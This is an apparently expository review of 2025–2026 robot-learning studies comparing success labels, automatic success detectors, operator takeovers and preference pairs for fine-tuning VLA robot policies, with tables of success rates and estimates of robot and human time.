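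A success label takes a second or two from someone who is already watching, and it is much more informative after pretraining than before. Each label provides 0.92 bits if the policy succeeds two thirds of the time, compared with 0.08 if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The information falls again as the policy improves, to 0.29 bits at a success rate of 95%. Robot time is usually scarcer than labelling time because every success label needs a new attempt, whereas people can compare existing recordings.

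### Twenty minutes of practice with automatic success checks

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, fine-tuned the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ on eight tasks with a single arm. They first trained it to copy 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, which gave an average success rate of 68%. The robot then practised, choosing its movements as follows:

1. The VLA proposes eight short sequences of actions, each lasting less than a second.
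2. A small second network makes a slightly altered copy of each one.
3. A critic estimates the return of all 16 sequences, and the robot carries out the best.

The critic learns from a sparse reward for success, and the second network learns to make changes that the critic scores highly. The VLA keeps training by imitation. A person watches and can take over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves the arm in any direction. Takeovers were most frequent early in training and eventually stopped.

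The reward did not come from a person. For each task, the team wrote a program that detects success. The flower task, for example, counts as a success if the gripper is in the target area and no camera sees any stem below the mouth of the bottle. The detectors were right more than 95% of the time. A person judged only the final trials, 30 per task:

| Task | Demonstrations | Minutes of practice | Successes before practice | Successes with HG-DAgger | Successes with EXPO-FT |
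|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping an egg | 25 | 18 | 16 | 18 | 30 |
| Hanging the first light bulb | 40 | 18 | 23 | 18 | 30 |
| Hanging the second light bulb | 30 | 35 | 21 | 25 | 30 |
| Plugging in the lights | 25 | 16 | 23 | 24 | 30 |
| Scooping candy | 20 | 20 | 22 | 28 | 30 |
| Picking up a cube | 10 | 14 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| Putting a flower in a bottle | 25 | 14 | 14 | 24 | 30 |
| Potting a pool ball | 30 | 18 | 23 | 14 | 30 |

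HG-DAgger also uses human takeovers, but the policy only imitates them and receives no reward. It averaged 22 successes out of 30, and on two tasks it did worse than before practice. EXPO-FT succeeded in all 240 trials. The evidence for any single task is weaker, because a policy with a 90% success rate would succeed in all 30 trials about 4% of the time.

Dong and colleagues also trained on the cube and egg tasks without takeovers. The policy still reached 30 out of 30 but needed substantially more practice. The success reward was enough to teach these tasks, and the takeovers saved robot time.

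The average of 19 minutes counts only the time when the robot was moving. The training settings imply roughly 50 to 250 attempts per task. The pool shot took about 250 attempts of four seconds each, and a person put the balls back after every one. If each reset took 20 seconds, the resets would have taken 83 minutes in total, more than four times as long as the practice. The team also had to write and test eight success detectors, and the paper doesn't report how much work that took.

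### A person marks each attempt

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) had a person provide the reward. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.6}$, a later model in the same series, to drive in a screw, fasten a zip tie, and plug in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Some of these tasks require sub-millimetre accuracy.

The VLA first learns from one to ten hours of demonstrations per task and then stays fixed. An added network compresses its internal activity into one short list of numbers, the RL token, from which two much smaller networks learn. One is a critic. The other receives the VLA's proposed movement for the next fifth of a second, $\tilde{a}$, and outputs a revised movement, *a*. Training minimises

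$$-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde{a}\rVert^2$$

where *x* is the RL token together with the robot's own position, and *Q* is the critic's estimate of the return. The second term penalises large departures from the VLA's proposal. In half of the training examples, the program hides the proposal so that the network cannot simply copy it.

During training, the operator lets the VLA do the easy part of the task, hands control to the new policy for the difficult part, takes over if necessary, and marks the result. Each task took 400 to 1,000 attempts and produced between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data.

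Success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA was already reliable with the charger and the Ethernet cable, but it became faster, completing the difficult part in about a third of the time. Labels that record only success or failure can train a policy to be faster because discounting makes earlier successes worth more. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 and one after 100 steps is worth 0.37.

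The policy also learned to keep pressing and wiggle the Ethernet plug if it did not go in at once, which nobody had demonstrated. Half of its insertions were faster than every demonstration. A policy that imitated the operator's takeovers had a similar success rate but was slower. An advantage of success labels over corrections is that success labels leave the robot free to find a better method than the operator's.

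On the Ethernet task, the new policy overtook the alternatives after five minutes of robot data, about 40 minutes into the experiment. Resets and other overhead made up most of the difference. Labeling the results was a small part of the work, since even 1,000 labels at two seconds each take only 33 minutes. Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models could replace the operator's labels, as Robometer did in other experiments.

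### What a takeover adds to a comparison

A takeover can also serve as a preference. If an operator stops the robot and steers it elsewhere, they presumably consider their own action better than the robot's. Four recent methods learn from takeovers in this way, and three of them use no reward.

A takeover, however, gives the robot much more information than a comparison. Suppose a USB plug is 2 mm to the right of its socket. A person comparing two clips can say which attempt came closer, but the robot still has to discover what it should have done. An operator who takes over moves the plug 2 mm to the left and pushes it in, which gives the robot the right action as well as the judgement. At 30 steps a second and seven numbers per step, a three-second takeover records 630 numbers. Neighbouring steps are similar, but these numbers still hold far more information than the single bit from a comparison.

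The number of takeovers isn't directly comparable to the number of labels. Fifty takeovers are closer to 50 short demonstrations than to 50 labels, and a policy can learn from them by imitation without any preference method. To show that the preference method helps, a study has to compare it with imitation of the same takeovers.

Takeovers also require more skill and attention than comparisons. A comparison takes 3 to 5 seconds, and people can make it later from a recording, with no special skill. A takeover may be just as short, but the operator must know how to steer the robot and must watch every attempt closely enough to step in before something breaks, so steering takes up only a small part of the operator's time.

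### Finding the rejected action

A preference pair needs a better and a worse behaviour that should both start from the same situation. This is difficult on a real robot, which cannot, for example, undo a spilled drink and try again. The reward-free methods solve this problem in different ways.

*FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects preference pairs by rewinding the robot after a mistake. When the operator sees a mistake, the arms move back to where they were shortly before it began. A headset shows the camera image from that moment so the operator can put the objects back in place, then demonstrate the right movement. The undone movement becomes the rejected trajectory, and the demonstration becomes the preferred one. The team used a two-armed robot and collected 90 to 161 pairs per task over three rounds, updating the policy after each round.

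The two trajectories soon separate, so most states have only one of the two actions. For each state on the failed path, the program draws a smooth curve from there to the operator's path and uses the movement along it as the preferred action, which gives a synthetic preference pair. States on the operator's path have no rejected action, so there the policy only learns to imitate the operator.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid rewinding with HAPO, the method they introduce in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. HAPO marks the ten steps before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions as desirable, including robot actions that the operator let pass. Training makes desirable actions more likely than they were under the policy before the update, and undesirable ones less likely, without pairing them. Training also gives extra weight to corrections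 the policy still gets wrong and mistakes it would still repeat.

Ten steps lasted half a second in the real-robot experiment, so if a mistake began one second before the operator reacted, HAPO would treat the first half of the mistake as good behaviour. Rewinding avoids this error because the operator chooses where the mistake started, but it takes more of the operator's time.

*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cuts each operator takeover into overlapping ten-step windows, each lasting a third of a second. For every window, the original policy generates the movement it would have made from the same starting point, and the program labels the operator's movement as better. The robot never carries out the rejected movement. A three-second takeover yields 81 pairs, but they overlap so much that they provide only as much information as far fewer independent pairs.

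These labels assume that the operator's action is always better, though the policy's proposal might sometimes have worked just as well. When Tang and colleagues reversed labels at random, average success fell to 63.5%, below the 69% the policy achieved without guidance.

### How the pairs change the policy

FlowPRO's training objective addresses a weakness of DPO. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected action, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one falls further. In a test on packing cosmetics, a policy trained with DPO alone ended up further from the operator's actions than it started, and succeeded 13% of the time.

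Wu and colleagues add a penalty for each action in the pair:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(r) + \ln \sigma(-r)\big], \qquad \sigma(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-r}}$$

Here *r* measures how much better the policy fits the action than the previous version did. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when *r* is 0, and rises to 2.5 when *r* is 5 or −5. It lets the policy move towards one action and away from the other, but not far from where it started. A third term trains the policy to imitate the preferred action directly.

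PreferenceFlow leaves the VLA, $\pi_{0.5}$, unchanged and trains a separate network on the pairs to score actions, using the Bradley-Terry model. As $\pi_{0.5}$ refines random numbers into a movement, the program nudges each intermediate result in the direction that raises the score. The network also trains on the original demonstrations, where it learns to leave the movement alone. Without this extra training, average success was 5% at the same nudging strength.

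### How much the rejected actions contribute

All three reward-free studies include a policy that imitated the same takeovers and ignored the rejected actions. The FlowPRO figures are averages over four tasks for the version that started from $\pi_{0.5}$, and its imitation baseline showed the corrections to the policy as often as FlowPRO did:

| Method | Tasks | Imitating the takeovers | Learning from preferences as well |
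|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPRO | 4 | 90% | 97% |
| PreferenceFlow | 4 | 85% | 91% |
| HAPO | 1 | 65% | 85% |

The preference methods did better each time, but imitation accounts for much of the improvement. Without takeovers, the PreferenceFlow policy succeeded 69% of the time. Imitating the takeovers added 15.5 percentage points, for 169 successes in 200 trials, and the preference method added another 6 points, for 181. The 6-point gain could still be chance. HAPO succeeded 17 times against 13, with only 20 trials per method.

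FlowPRO has the strongest evidence that rejected actions help. After one round of training on the cosmetics task, imitation succeeded 90% of the time and the full method 94%. When the objects started in places the demonstrations had not covered, imitation fell to 75% and the full method only to 91%. Rejected actions seem to be most useful in these unfamiliar positions, where the policy is more likely to drift towards an old mistake.

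How training uses the corrections can matter as much as the preferences. DAgger, a simpler imitation baseline, mixed the corrections with hundreds of older demonstrations and averaged 85%, five points below the baseline in the table. A version of FlowPRO that compared whole trajectories instead of single states averaged 92%, between imitation and the full method.

The mistakes used for training also have to be ones the robot would actually make. In simulated tests with OpenVLA, HAPO raised the average success rate from about 40% to 48% with 50 takeover trajectories per task. Xia and colleagues also tried DPO on synthetic preference pairs, in which the rejected actions were the policy's own actions with random noise added. This version reached only 37%, which they attribute to the lack of realistic errors.

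PreferenceFlow raised average success from 69% to 78.5% with ten takeover episodes per task, to 83.5% with 20, and to 90.5% with 50. The operator steered for about two to five seconds in total per episode, so the first ten episodes for each task required less than a minute of steering.

### When preferences need a reward as well

The reward-free methods all start from a VLA that can already do much of the task. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a few demonstrations and a small network that has never controlled a robot. It combines takeovers with a sparse reward from an image classifier trained to recognise success. A Franka arm learned to press a bell, push a ball and move a bag of sand.

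At each step of a takeover, the program stores the operator's action $a_p$ and the action the policy had proposed, $a_w$. The policy trains on the reward in the usual way and also minimises

$$w\,\big(\lVert a - a_p\rVert - \lVert a - a_w\rVert\big)$$

which pulls its action *a* towards the operator's and away from the rejected one. The weight *w* depends on the situation. It rises if the critic rates the operator's action above the policy's current choice, and falls once the policy has caught up. If the critic's estimates are 0.8 for the operator and 0.3 for the policy, for example, the target for *w* is 0.62, and with the estimates reversed it is 0.38. Where nobody has taken over, training pushes *w* towards 0.

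The table gives success rates without human help:

| Method | What it learns from | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Takeovers, by imitation | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | Takeovers as preferences | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| HIL-SERL | Reward and takeovers | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SILRI | Reward and imitation of takeovers | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | Reward and takeovers as preferences | 100% | 70% | 68% |

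HACO, the only one of these methods to learn from preferences without a reward, almost never succeeded. OHP-RL fell from 100% to 34% on the bell task when Mo and colleagues removed the part of its training that uses the reward. The starting policies explain well why these results seem to contradict those of FlowPRO and PreferenceFlow. Takeovers correct a policy only in the situations where they happen. A pretrained VLA can already handle most of the rest of the task, but a new network has to learn it, and it can do so from the reward, which covers every attempt.

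Preferences conveyed how the arm should press the bell, which the reward did not. The operators wanted the arm to press from above, because a push from the side can tip the bell over. A policy trained without preferences often moved sideways near the bell, since the reward only registers success.

In a further test on the sandbag task, the operators only moved the arm away from danger, without guiding it towards the goal. Their actions still showed what was wrong but were no longer good demonstrations. Success dropped from 66% to 30% with SILRI, which imitates takeovers, and from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL. Treating takeovers as preferences may therefore help most when the operator is unskilled or in a hurry.

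### Human minutes and robot minutes

The table compares the six methods. Demonstrations are counted per task, robot time covers only the practice after the demonstrations, and a dash means the study gives no figure.

| Method | Starting policy | Demonstrations | Feedback during practice | Robot time | Human time during practice | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPO-FT | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10–40 | Automatic success checks, takeovers | 14–35 minutes | – | 100% |
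| RL Token | $\pi_{0.6}$ | 1–10 hours | 400–1,000 success labels, takeovers | 15 minutes to 5 hours | About 40 minutes for 5 minutes of Ethernet data | 65% on screws |
| FlowPRO | $\pi_0$ or $\pi_{0.5}$ | 298–773 | 90–161 takeovers with rewinding | – | – | 92–99% |
| HAPO | OpenVLA | 100 | 20 attempts with takeovers | – | – | 85% |
| PreferenceFlow | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 50 | 50 attempts with takeovers | – | 2–4 minutes of steering | 88–92% |
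| OHP-RL | New small network | A small set | Automatic success checks, takeovers | – | – | 68–100% |

The success rates do not show which methods are better, because the robots and tasks differ. For example, fastening a zip tie is harder than picking up a cube.

Only the papers on the two reward-driven VLA methods report robot time. The preference studies count takeovers or pairs. A takeover happens only when the robot is about to fail, so these counts leave out the attempts that needed no takeover. If the policy fails in one attempt out of ten, collecting 30 takeovers requires about 300 attempts, and the robot time per takeover grows as the policy improves. It would be highest in FlowPRO's last round, which used 30 new pairs for each task.

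The papers report human time even less completely. In PreferenceFlow, 50 episodes contained between 100 and 250 seconds of steering. If each attempt took 20 seconds and each reset another 10, the operator was busy for 25 minutes, at least six times as long as the steering. FlowPRO's rewinding adds another reset to every correction. Its operators rated the system well overall, but only about 56% agreed that resetting was quick and took little extra effort. EXPO-FT does not report the time spent on resets, on takeovers or on writing the success detectors.

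Demonstrations probably took longer than any of this. FlowPRO's DAgger policies, which imitated people, took 28 to 57 seconds per attempt. If people worked at that speed, FlowPRO's demonstrations took 2.5 to 6.5 hours per task, not counting resets. RL Token's demonstrations took up to ten hours. EXPO-FT used far fewer demonstrations, which may save more human time than choosing between success labels and preferences.

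### Both sources on the same robot

*PreferenceFlow* comes closest to a direct test of preferences against success labels. Tang and colleagues compared their own method, which uses preferences from takeovers, with QGF, which nudges the policy in the same way but uses a critic they trained on 100 recordings labelled as successes or failures. Both methods used the same Franka arm, fixed $\pi_{0.5}$ policy, four insertion tasks and scoring network design. The preferences raised average success from 69% to 90.5%, and the success labels raised it to 76%.

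The comparison favours takeovers in several ways. The critic's 100 labels contain at most 100 bits, while the takeovers also show the right actions. The policy that only imitated the takeovers also scored well above the critic, at 84.5%, so most of the gap probably comes from those actions and not from learning preferences. The critic's successful examples were all human demonstrations and its failed ones were all the robot's own attempts, so it could have learned to recognise human movement instead of good movement. The critic also learned only from fixed recordings, whereas the policies in EXPO-FT and RL Token kept practising and received a new reward after each attempt.

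FlowPRO's experiments include a baseline named after $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a VLA that originally learned from rewards through a value function. Wu and colleagues removed the value function and trained the baseline on their own preference labels, so this test compares two ways of using the same feedback. Dong and colleagues compared takeovers with and without a reward, starting from the same policy, but the version without a reward used imitation instead of preferences.

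None of the six studies compares success labels with preferences using equal amounts of human time and robot time. People don't compare pairs of clips in any of them either, so the studies don't show how many such comparisons it would take to fine-tune a VLA on a real robot.
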